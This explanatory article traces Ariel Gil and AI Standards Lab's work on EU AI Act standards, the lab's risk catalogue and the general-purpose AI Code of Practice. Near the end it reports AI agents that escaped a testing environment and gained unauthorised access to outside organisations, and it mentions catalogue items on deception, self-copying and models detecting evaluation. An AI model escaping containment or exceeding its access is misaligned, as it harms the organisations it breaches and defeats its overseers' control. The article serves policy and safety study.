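# Ariel Gil and AI Standards Lab: AI safety research and the EU's AI standards

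## How EU AI standards work and how the lab began, 2021 to early 2024

Ariel Gil is a mechatronics engineer who moved into AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, and co-founded AI Standards Lab in 2023. The lab is a small nonprofit that turns AI safety research into text that standards writers can use. Most of its early work went towards the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU published in its final form in July 2024. The Act sets out what makers of AI systems have to achieve and mostly leaves the methods to technical standards. Outsiders can get text into those standards, but the process is slow and has several stages of approval.

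### From legal duty to technical standard

For example, Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (one in a use or product that the Act lists as high-risk) to take measures against the system's hazards until the remaining, or "residual", risk is "judged to be acceptable". Under Article 8(1), that judgement has to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. In EU standardisation, "state of the art" means technical capability that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. The two articles don't specify who has to find the risk acceptable, or how to estimate it.

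Lawmakers deliberately left those questions to harmonised standards. These are European standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) liken them to officially approved manuals in an online guide that Koen Holtman and Tekla Emborg updated in 2025. Holtman also led the project that became the lab.

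The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which on 22 May 2023 asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations, to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by 30 April 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and risk management. The request on risk management is about as general as the law itself. According to *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, by the law firm CMS, the Commission wanted requirements for a continuous process, repeated throughout a system's life, that prevents or minimises risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

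CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and gave the drafting to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The committee had been meeting since June 2021, so its members worked for about three years while the EU was still writing the law. National standards bodies appoint the technical experts who write the drafts. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts, who may not share working drafts or details of ongoing discussions with outsiders. A draft moves forward only when the experts reach consensus. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment, but do not write the drafts. The Commission's in-house Joint Research Centre warned that writing a standard from scratch in this way can take a long time. It also noted that the request calls for measures to include small companies and civil society, not just large firms.

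Drafting for Article 9 was at an early stage in the spring of 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a public newsletter on the committee's work from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that the responsible working group was close to agreeing a table of contents. The group planned to derive some requirements from Article 9 itself and others from the state of the art that Article 8(1) brings in. Pouget and colleagues give examples of what a standard could add. It could specify whose acceptance of the remaining risk counts, or describe a panel of people who know both the technology and the field of use and who would judge that risk together. It could also contain checklists of hazards that any competent practitioner should know about. People outside the committee can help to write such checklists. Pouget and colleagues doubt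 that the standard could contain many numbers. A food safety standard can set a numerical limit on the lead in a product because laboratories have decades of experience with such products. AI is too varied and too new for that, so the standards would have to rely on expert judgement.

A finished draft goes to the national bodies for enquiry, a round of voting and comment. Suppose the draft requires providers to consult the people a system affects before judging its risk acceptable, and countries disagree over whether to tighten that clause or remove it. The experts can look for a compromise, reject one side's comments and risk a "no" from that country later, or drop the clause. Dropping it may get the standard approved but can leave it covering less than the Commission asked for. After enquiry, the national bodies hold a formal vote to accept or reject the text, and may propose only minor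 edits. If they accept it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which readers usually have to buy.

A published standard gains special legal effect only after the Commission has checked it against the request and the Act and cited it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product has to show that it falls short. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. Providers may instead work out for themselves how to comply with Article 9, but then they don't get the presumption.

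### Rules for systems and rules for models

All ten subjects in the request concern high-risk AI systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from those models. Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act only in December 2023. The Commission official Antoine-Alexandre André described what this meant for standards writers in his slides, *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*. He stressed that the law would cover AI systems "AND" general-purpose models, with two tiers of rules for the models.

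A company that trains a large language model falls under the model rules. If a firm builds and sells a tool for sorting job applications on top of that model, the tool is a high-risk system and Article 9 applies to it. Providers of high-risk systems can use the harmonised standards to help them comply. Model providers can show that they meet the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code published in July 2025, but the code does not carry the presumption of conformity.

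This division was awkward for people coming from AI safety, who worry most about the most capable models, because JTC 21 had to write standards for systems. The most likely way to get text about the dangers of large models into the standards was to address high-risk systems that contain such a model. In the spring of 2023, while the model rules were still being negotiated, it was also one of the few ways available.

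### Gil, Holtman and the eighth AI Safety Camp

Gil's background is in medical devices. On his website, he describes himself as an early team member of a startup that built semi-autonomous robots for eye surgery, raised $50 million and grew to more than 50 people. He later worked on ultrasound diagnostics that use machine learning, and on a laser treatment for eye floaters, the specks that drift across some people's vision. At university he led a 35-person racing car team to 28th place out of 110 in an international competition. He writes that experience of engineering risk management informs his work on governance. His medical device experience is fairly directly relevant, since, according to ETUC, the JTC 21 group drafting the risk management standard expected to borrow from international standards on risk management for medical devices.

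He entered the field through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join a more experienced "research lead" on a project the lead has proposed. The eighth edition ran online from 4 March to 18 June 2023 and asked for at least ten hours a week (AI Safety Camp, 2023). When applications opened, the organisers could not promise any pay, because a grant they had counted on had fallen through. Most of the projects were technical or conceptual research, such as a study of whether language models explain their own answers consistently, but Holtman's project, "Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI Regulation", was about policy.

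The Center for Data Innovation describes Holtman as an independent researcher on the safety of AI systems who has a doctorate in software design from Eindhoven and previously worked as a systems architect in industrial research. He also sat on CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. The committee was short of people, and its *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* lists "People who can write (!)" among the talents it needed.

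Holtman's team set out to contribute written material. Its seven participants were Gil, Jonathan Claybrough, Christopher Denq, Anastasiia Gaidashenko, Rommel Songco, Edward Stevinson and Chin Ze Shen. Anthony Barrett, Siméon Campos, Banu Turkmen and others collaborated from outside. If each participant worked the camp's minimum of ten hours a week, the seven would have put in about a thousand hours in total.

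In a write-up published by AI Safety Camp (2023) after the programme, the team said it aimed to write text that "might find its way into future AI safety standards". It contrasted the EU's approach with the view, which it considered still popular in the United States, that voluntary guidelines would be enough. Its method was to rewrite findings from theoretical and applied research as draft passages for standards, in the format JTC 21 uses. Only Holtman and the outside collaborators who were also on the committee could then propose the text there.

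Most of the texts dealt with risk analysis and risk management for general-purpose AI and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). The team wrote them to fit within the legal scope of the AI Act while also lowering existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. It also coordinated with people working on similar standards in the United States around NIST, the federal standards agency. By the end it had draft texts, a working process and a plan for a "Phase 2" that would bring in new contributors and run to the end of 2023. The team believed it had shown that the process could scale, but it did not say how many texts it had written or name any that the committee had taken up.

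In the camp's last week Gil watched the European Parliament's debate on the Act, held on 13 June. The next day Parliament adopted a negotiating position that gave standards a more prominent place in the text (Leone de Castris and Thomas, 2023, *What role do standards play in the EU AI Act?*). Posting as Ariel on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, Gil wrote that he was surprised how many speakers treated existential risk as a real concern and mentioned the open letters about it. The topic had become much more mainstream, he wrote. In his account, the Act had begun as an attempt to uphold EU values such as fairness and transparency, and those "took a back seat, to some extent". He also noticed how much of the debate was about real-time biometric surveillance and whether police should have an exemption.

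One reader objected that fairness and transparency should not lose any importance. The reader wanted lawmakers to deal with the harms people already suffer as well as the uncertain and perhaps worse ones, and said that a world in which AI spares everyone but gives all power to some rich person "wouldn't be very nice". Gil did not dispute this. "It is still the EU, so those things aren't going anywhere," he replied, adding that protecting democracy had been a main theme of the biometrics debate, where speakers brought up social scoring in China. His post records one viewer's impression of a debate of about two hours, with no tally of speakers, and points raised in a debate don't necessarily become law. The post still gives a fair idea of the mood when the camp project became an organisation.

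### Staff and money

By January 2024 the project had a name and a website, and it was hiring. AI Standards Lab advertised for two or three full-time research analysts at $25 to $35 an hour, for eight to twelve months, starting in February or March. Applicants needed strong technical writing and experience in a field such as machine learning or safety engineering, but they did not have to live in the EU. The analysts would speed up JTC 21's work by distilling safety research into checklists of risk sources, harms and risk management measures, with a focus on frontier AI, the most capable systems. For some of this material, the lab planned to convert parts of a risk management profile for general-purpose AI that Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had just completed.

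The lab did not yet have the money to grow and said it was still "in the process of securing funding". At the advertised rates, the new posts would cost between $70,000 and $220,000 in wages.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, later recommended a similar sum, $200,000, to support the development of standards and risk management frameworks, according to its grant page, *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*. The grant was most likely made between the January 2024 advertisement and 2025, when AI Safety Camp listed it among grants to projects that had started at the camp. The list also includes three other grants to Holtman's project: $10,000 from Nonlinear, $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from AISTOF, another fund for AI safety work. The four grants total $594,000, more than two fifths of the $1.4 million that the camp counted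 for all its projects since its first edition.

Gil says the lab has raised over $1 million in total. He gives no breakdown, so he is the only source for more than $400,000 of that. Grants made after the camp drew up its list could account for it. He has since stepped back from the lab's daily work but advises it and sits on its board, and he manages technical research at Pivotal Research.

In January 2025 Gil wrote about the camp in a comment on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and the organisers later quoted him in their appeal for donations. He wrote that some camp projects were more promising than others, but that the camp gave people like him a chance "to jump right in". Without it, he guessed, he would have found full-time work in AI safety at least a year later. He added that a neglected idea that cannot yet meet a funder's bar can start on volunteer effort, and that grants come more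 easily once there are some results. The lab followed this path from unpaid project to funded nonprofit.

In the same comment he made the larger claim that, without the camp project, the EU standards "currently close to completion would be a lot weaker". Gil is a good judge of his own career, but his claim about the standards is harder to check. He was assessing his own organisation's work, the committee's rules kept the drafts confidential, and he pointed to no clause that the lab had changed. He also called the standards nearly complete too early, since CEN and CENELEC told the press that April that some of the work would run into 2026.

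## The case for safety expertise and the risk catalogue of 2024

Gil's claim that the EU standards would be weaker without the lab assumes that AI safety researchers know something a standards committee needs. The lab stated parts of the argument for this in an advertisement and a paper, and readers have to fill in the rest:

1. The AI Act sets its requirements in general terms. The lab took this for granted.
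2. Standards and codes of practice give those terms content. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call them "integral" to carrying out the Act's safety engineering requirements. Gil and Holtman are two of the paper's six authors, who all did the work at the lab.
3. Regulators enforce that content. AI Standards Lab invited researchers to get their results into standards "enforced by market regulators".
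4. A committee can use safety research only after someone has rewritten it in the language of standards. The lab described itself as a bridge between researchers and regulators and planned to convert papers into "standards language", but the "only" is a reconstruction.
5. The research is settled enough to be worth rewriting. The lab later argued this for knowledge of the risks, though not for every remedy.

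The lab worded its point about enforcement too strongly. Authorities enforce the Act, and harmonised standards are optional, although the presumption of conformity will probably make them the easiest route for most companies. The point about rewriting makes more sense as a claim about labour. Committee experts can read research papers, but they were short of people who could write, and they are more likely to use a paragraph that fits an existing draft than a long paper.

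### The comparison with medical robots

When someone asked Gil online which other industries had been confused about what safety required, he named his own. Medical standards cover little machine learning, he wrote, so a robotics company has to develop its own reasoning and convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in an audit. In effect, it has to write a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough) with no example to follow. Many companies avoid the risk by building robots that surgeons control or by using classical algorithms instead of deep learning. Others wait for a competitor to bring a product to market and then copy its approach, although no fully autonomous surgical robot had reached the market when he wrote.

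This is one engineer's impression, and he gave no count of companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that some medical device standards are general enough to cover devices that use AI. Both can be true, because a manufacturer can follow a general standard, identify and reduce hazards, and still not know what evidence would show that a neural network recognises a retina reliably.

The comparison between the two industries also hides a difference in regulation. Makers of surgical robots had to get past the FDA, so they responded to the gap with caution. A developer releasing a language model in 2023 had no such audit to pass and could go ahead despite the gap. Gil made a related point in another comment, posted as Ariel G., where he guessed that engineering had run ahead of science in machine learning partly because of hype and money. He also thought the stakes seem lower than in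 aerospace or medical robotics, so engineers are not scared into understanding their systems deeply. If he is right, AI developers need detailed standards more than makers of surgical robots do.

### From the literature to a catalogue

To write its checklists, the lab reviewed the AI safety literature and reworded it with the help of an internal style guide. Researchers usually write to persuade other researchers that a result is new, while a standards writer needs a few self-contained sentences that explain what a thing is. Some of the material was already partly in this form, such as the Berkeley profile that the lab planned to convert. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) have since updated that profile, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, and Berkeley has mapped the profile's guidance to key standards and regulations.

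In October 2024 the lab published a large catalogue of this kind. Gipiškis and colleagues set out to identify the sources of short- and long-term risk from developing and deploying general-purpose models and systems, and the established and experimental methods for managing the systemic risks at different points in the supply chain. To their knowledge, nobody had documented both at length in text that was self-contained and neutral between regulatory frameworks. The closest work they knew of, MIT's AI Risk Repository, is a directory of risks that doesn't include measures for managing them.

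They took most of their definitions from the Act and from existing standards. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Harm is a negative event or social development that causes damage or loss to people, property or the environment, so it can include a slow loss of trust in public institutions as well as an accident. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A risk management measure is a step meant to lower risk, alone or combined with others.

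The catalogue can list the same technique as both a measure and a risk source. For example, it lists a robustness certificate, which is a proof that a model will withstand attacks up to a certain strength, as a measure. The next item lists the certificate as a risk source, because an attacker who knows where the certified region ends can aim just outside it.

Each item has a label ("Risk source" or "Risk management measure"), a title and a description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook, often with an example. The item on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not later, gives an example that a committee member with no background in machine learning can follow. A scheduling chatbot's user booked meetings only at restaurants before COVID-19. When the user asks for an online meeting during the pandemic, the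 chatbot tries to persuade them that the restaurant is safe. It is still good at scheduling, but it has learned to schedule meetings at restaurants rather than where the user wants.

The catalogue proper fills sections 4 to 10 of the paper. Counting the items one by one gives 192:

| Section | Subject | Risk sources | Measures | Measures marked "Experimental" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Model development | 16 | 11 | 3 |
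| 5 | Model evaluations | 26 | 27 | 6 |
| 6 | Attacks and failure modes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Agency (systems that act to achieve an objective) | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | Deployment | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| 9 | Cybersecurity | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | Impacts of AI | 38 | 9 | 1 |
| | Total | 109 | 83 | 15 |

The risks range from sloppy data collection to AI systems that copy themselves to other computers, and the measures from risk matrices to training models on low-carbon electricity. Some of the unevenness comes from how the entries are grouped. Watermarks for AI output, for instance, are listed under deployment, although they also bear on the impersonation and disinformation listed under impacts. One of the 83 measures, "Release strategy disagreement between developers", looks mislabelled because its text describes a problem. If a single developer releases a capable model without restrictions, malicious actors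 can use that one, and the other developers' restrictions achieve little.

Many of the catalogue's measures for evaluations are ways of evaluating a model, such as benchmarking and red teaming (simulated attacks to find a model's weaknesses). Fewer address evaluations that go wrong. The subsection on general evaluations lists seven risk sources and three measures, two of them experimental. In an undated poster about the catalogue, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues pointed out this shortage and warned that providers might wrongly conclude that they had managed a risk.

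The whole catalogue is in the public domain, so anyone may copy its text into another document, change it and leave out the attribution. It also avoids copying significant passages from its sources, so that a standards body could reuse the text without infringing somebody else's copyright.

### One item from checklist to requirement

The paper includes a diagram of the process the catalogue is meant to support, which a provider runs on a trained model before deciding whether to release it. Engineers identify what could go wrong, choose measures and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they repeat the process and may have to change the model itself. The risk sources are for step B, identification, where the main danger is overlooking something. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend using several tools for this step, including experienced specialists and checklists, because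 safety engineers assume that people make mistakes. According to the text, the measures are for steps C, G and H, though the diagram's caption omits H, which depends on how the provider monitors the model. The catalogue has no items for step F, judging that the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its model is dangerously good at finding security holes in software. It has decided that a model scoring under 50% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions with an answer key needs no extra safeguards, and its model scores 47%.

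At step B, an engineer working down the checklist reaches the risk source "Benchmarks may not accurately evaluate capabilities", which gives the engineer reason to doubt the 47%. According to the risk source's description, a score can be too low if the test is not comprehensive or if the capability only shows in a complicated set-up, such as a realistic programming task. A score can be too high if the developer trained the model on the benchmark's contents.

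The same subsection offers a measure called "Statistical data quality reports for benchmarks". When a benchmark is too large to find and remove every flawed question, evaluators check a random sample and report how often errors occur and of what kind. The team checks 400 questions and finds that the answer key is wrong for 24 of them, or 6%. If the model answered all such questions correctly, those answers were marked wrong, and its real score could be as high as 53%, or about 55% allowing for sampling error. The model may therefore be above the threshold, so the team cannot rely on the score when it judges the remaining risk. It can correct the key and test again, or bring in red teamers, whose results, according to another item, can be more accurate but take more resources.

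The measure addresses only part of the risk source. It can't show whether the model saw the questions in training, which is covered by a separate item on comparing the training data with the benchmark and publishing the overlap. A clean answer key also doesn't help if the capability appears only in a realistic set-up.

A standards writer would still have to add a lot to turn this into a requirement. The clause might read, "A provider that cites a benchmark score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability shall check a random sample of at least 400 questions, record the error rate, and disregard the score if the errors could carry it over the threshold." The catalogue supplies the random sample and the report of errors. The drafter has to decide who has the duty, what triggers it, how large the sample should be and what follows from a bad result, and then defend the number 400 to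 colleagues who would prefer 100 or 1,000. Somebody also has to choose the 50% threshold, so even this small clause needs two numbers, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that AI standards could contain many.

### Established and experimental measures

The European Commission's standardisation request describes the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research but must rest on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. This does not forbid drafters from including a new technique, but they would have to argue that it is already accepted practice, and much AI safety research is too new for that.

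Gipiškis and colleagues respond by treating risks and remedies differently. They believe that knowledge of all the risk sources they list is part of the state of the art, but they mark 15 of the measures as "Experimental", typically because the researchers who proposed them warn that the drawbacks are poorly understood or that the method is still at a research stage. This distinction seems reasonable, since engineers often know that a part fails before they know how to prevent it. It also lets drafters include a risk in a standard before there is a proven remedy.

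The assumption that the research is settled enough to rewrite is weakest for the risks that the lab's founders cared about most. Section 7 covers deception, misdirected goals and self-copying systems, which are close to the worries that brought the camp team to standards. Three of its five measures are experimental. The other two are tests, one for truthful answers and one for whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated. A drafter who used only established measures could therefore require providers to consider deception and to test for some signs of it, but would find nothing in that section that prevents it. There is no measure at all for persuasion.

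The labels are not a perfect guide either. The catalogue proposes paraphrasing a model's text to remove hidden messages, and giving users a dashboard of the model's internal state, such as its representation of the user. Neither is labelled experimental, though each item cites only one source and neither was common practice in 2024. Some descriptions are also out of date. According to one item, current systems "do not significantly aid" someone trying to build weapons. That judgement was about the models of 2024, and a drafter should check it before copying it.

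*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) raises a broader doubt. It finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", and adds that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. It sorts the open problems into those where experts disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established frameworks, and those where everyone agrees but companies fall short. Rewriting research as standards text helps most with the last group, because it gives companies something definite to follow, but it cannot produce agreement that researchers have not reached. The paper's 29 authors include four of the catalogue's six (Gil, Gipiškis, Chin and Holtman), though the authors do not necessarily endorse all of it, according to a note on the paper. If the paper is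 right, a committee also needs people who know the research well enough to argue over a draft.

### When to act and how much risk to accept

The catalogue is meant to keep the question "what is it?" separate from "when to use it?", and it does so with a few lapses. One is the item on backup systems, which says that an aircraft with AI in its landing gear must have a mechanical or hydraulic alternative. The separation helps in a committee that works by consensus, because two countries that disagree over whether to require red teaming can still agree on a description of it. Regulators outside the EU can also use the same text.

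But Article 9 is vague about when to act and how far to go, and the catalogue does not help much with either. It leaves the ranking of risks to whoever analyses a particular system. A provider could pick the cheap measures from an unranked list of 83 and call the result risk management. The catalogue acknowledges this temptation, noting that a red-teaming exercise can take hundreds of hours and delay a launch, and that at worst a company ends up "safetywashing", giving an impression of safety without the work behind it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, similarly warns that organisations may do nearly anything that touches on AI risk and believe, or claim, that they are managing it.

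The authors call step F arguably the most difficult because it combines a technical judgement with a moral one. They argue that, under the AI Act, the safety team and its managers should not make the moral judgement alone, and that making it should involve finding out what society as a whole considers acceptable. Engineers in an older industry may be able to look up a threshold in a standard that the legislator has approved, but general-purpose AI has no such threshold. The authors therefore suggest that legislators and standards writers define tools and processes for the judgement, and go no further. This leaves the committee to answer the hardest question in Article 9, but the choice is defensible because six researchers have no mandate to decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

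### Use by others since 2024

The clearest documented use of the catalogue is by the MIT group. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents for a study that came out as a draft in July 2025 and as a fuller paper that December. They took 83 from the lab's catalogue, more than from any other document except those from NIST, the British government and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Berkeley profile supplied 80. The December paper still used the 2024 text of the catalogue.

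In the July draft, the MIT group singled out the catalogue's way of linking risk sources to measures as "a promising approach". The link is looser than that suggests, because the standard format has no field that ties a measure to a source. Readers mostly have to infer the connection from items placed near each other, as with the benchmark reports.

The MIT group chose documents it considered foundational and widely discussed, so its study is good evidence that other researchers noticed the catalogue. The study does not show whether a regulator or standards committee used the text, which would be hard to establish because committee drafts are confidential and the public-domain licence lets a drafter copy a paragraph without naming the lab.

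## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

The standards JTC 21 was writing cover high-risk systems. General-purpose models had no European standard in 2024, and the Act's rules for them would apply from 2 August 2025, too soon for a standards committee to produce one. The Act therefore uses the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard replaces it. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the American think tank CSIS, the code's role under Article 56 is to spell out what these rules require in practice.

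### Drafting the code

Independent experts wrote the code for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They chaired four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical measures and governance for models with systemic risk. Partnership on AI, one of the participants, reports in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, governments and civil society groups took part.

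The drafting rounds were quick. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on 14 November 2024, and in its opening statement the chairs gave participants until 28 November to comment in writing. The second draft followed on 19 December, with a survey the same day and working group meetings in mid-January, according to a European Commission timeline. Comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* were due by 30 March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July.

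The Code's drafting process was easier for a small organisation to join than a standards committee. Participants could comment directly, without finding a committee member to propose their text, and the drafts were public. But the chairs did not need anyone's agreement to a clause, so a participant who objected could not delay the text the way a national standards body can delay a standard.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

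The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Its first commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), is to write a framework for assessing and reducing those risks. The provider must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

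For each model, the provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and repeat the process, and it may not go ahead until the risks are acceptable. The code includes a procedure for deciding acceptability, which the lab's 2024 catalogue of risks and measures did not cover. Providers must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one they have not yet reached, and leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that users might get around.

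In the earlier example of a model that scores 47% on a hacking test with a limit of 50%, the provider has to consider not only that score but also how much better the model might do with better prompting or tools. If these could add more than three points, the model could exceed the limit. The provider still chooses the 50% limit itself, but has to justify it in a document that the regulator will read.

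Before release, the provider also sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. After release, it must monitor the model. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with few safety restrictions, unless a similarly safe model is available. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. It must report serious incidents by tight deadlines, such as two days when critical infrastructure is affected.

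### How much of this companies already did

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft with what companies had already published. Its eight authors include Gil, as well as Gipiškis and Chin, who worked with him on the catalogue. For each measure in the draft's safety and security section (commitments II.1 to II.16), the team looked for relevant passages in documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The documents included frontier safety frameworks, in which companies say how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and model cards, which describe a model and its test results.

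For most of the measures, the team found relevant passages from at least five companies. This makes it hard to argue that the draft as a whole was unrealistic. If a company called a measure impossible, a drafter could reply by quoting a competitor. But five is less than half of the companies, and some measures had fewer, so the draft went well beyond what the industry as a whole had put in writing.

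A relevant passage is also fairly weak evidence that a company meets a measure. If a measure requires an outside assessment before release, a policy that says "we may consult external experts where appropriate" is relevant but doesn't meet the requirement. Companies can also ignore their own policies, or do sensible things that they never publish. Stelling and colleagues say that their report does not indicate legal compliance, and they take no position on whether the code or the companies' policies are any good. The experts also revised the third draft before July, so a passage that matches that draft may not match the final code.

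### Gil and Hernández on alignment and interpretability

In April 2025, the Commission was also collecting comments on its companion guidelines on which models and providers the rules cover. Katalina Hernández (2025), a lawyer who had moved into AI safety, urged safety researchers to respond in *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*. She published the post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers.

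Much of the post explains thresholds. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. For the usual type of language model, the Commission proposed estimating this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of words). By that formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while a model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would be just above it. Hernández doubted that computing power was the best measure of risk, though she thought safety researchers might be able to build on it.

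Her larger fear was that the rules would concentrate on copyright and vague definitions of bias, and miss alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Companies might end up complying only for show.

Gil replied that he wouldn't call AI safety under-represented in the EU, and that it would be easier to argue the opposite. Many safety organisations, including his own, had supported the code, and almost all the chairs and vice-chairs were respected governance researchers. He still thought it was good for people to send feedback.

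Hernández wrote in reply that the third draft treated misalignment as something that might be relevant to include and did not specify how providers should document it. The draft didn't mention interpretability. Both could be right, because he was describing who took part and she was describing what they had written.

Gil wrote that opinions on the draft varied among the people he worked with, "but we are generally happy". The draft's list of selected systemic risks included loss of control, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. (Loss of control stayed on the list in the final code.) On interpretability, he wrote that the code was meant to be based on outcomes, and that it mentioned evaluations mainly because the Act does. He thought interpretability techniques were not yet good enough to be mandatory for reducing systemic risk, so the code probably shouldn't prescribe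 them.

In her answer, Hernández quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei also thought it was too early to require companies to examine their models with interpretability tools, but supported making them disclose how they use such tools in testing. Hernández agreed with Gil that, at this stage, even a disclosure rule would not be very useful in an outcome-based code, and hoped this would change soon. She conceded more than she had to, since Gil had argued against prescribing the techniques, and a company can disclose what it tried even if the technique doesn't work very well.

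### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Another commenter in the thread thought that EU rules of this kind had little value. The commenter wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek are all based outside the EU and might leave its market or withhold their latest models if the rules became too burdensome. The commenter argued that the AI race would then continue elsewhere, so Europeans would still suffer the consequences if alignment is hard, and would fall behind while other countries got the benefits if it is easy.

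Hernández replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already the main signatories. But there was no final code to sign yet, and Gil had noted that he knew of no company that had publicly said it would sign. When asked for evidence, Hernández said the three had expressed willingness but were still lobbying. Meta was the only large provider she had heard refuse.

She was right about all three. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a short online summary of the process. Of the five companies the commenter named, only DeepSeek is missing from the list.

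But signing placed a fairly small burden on the companies. Gil had pointed out that, apart from copyright, most of the draft matched the companies' own safety policies, and the AI Office could not enforce the rules for another year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

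The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The code's safety chapter covers all three. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

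In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. That summer, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

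Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research and testing. The code's wording seems broader, since signatories commit to managing risk throughout a model's life, including before release. It is unclear whether the AI Office could enforce that commitment if the Act does not apply.

The Commission has threatened stronger measures than it has taken. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from that month in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU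 to follow up its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs more capacity to verify. Before the AI Office's full powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The big American signatories have not left, but the EU has not yet imposed anything burdensome enough to make them consider leaving. They may still be withholding some models from the EU. In September the Commission would not comment on which versions were available there.

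### Was the lab a "key contributor"?

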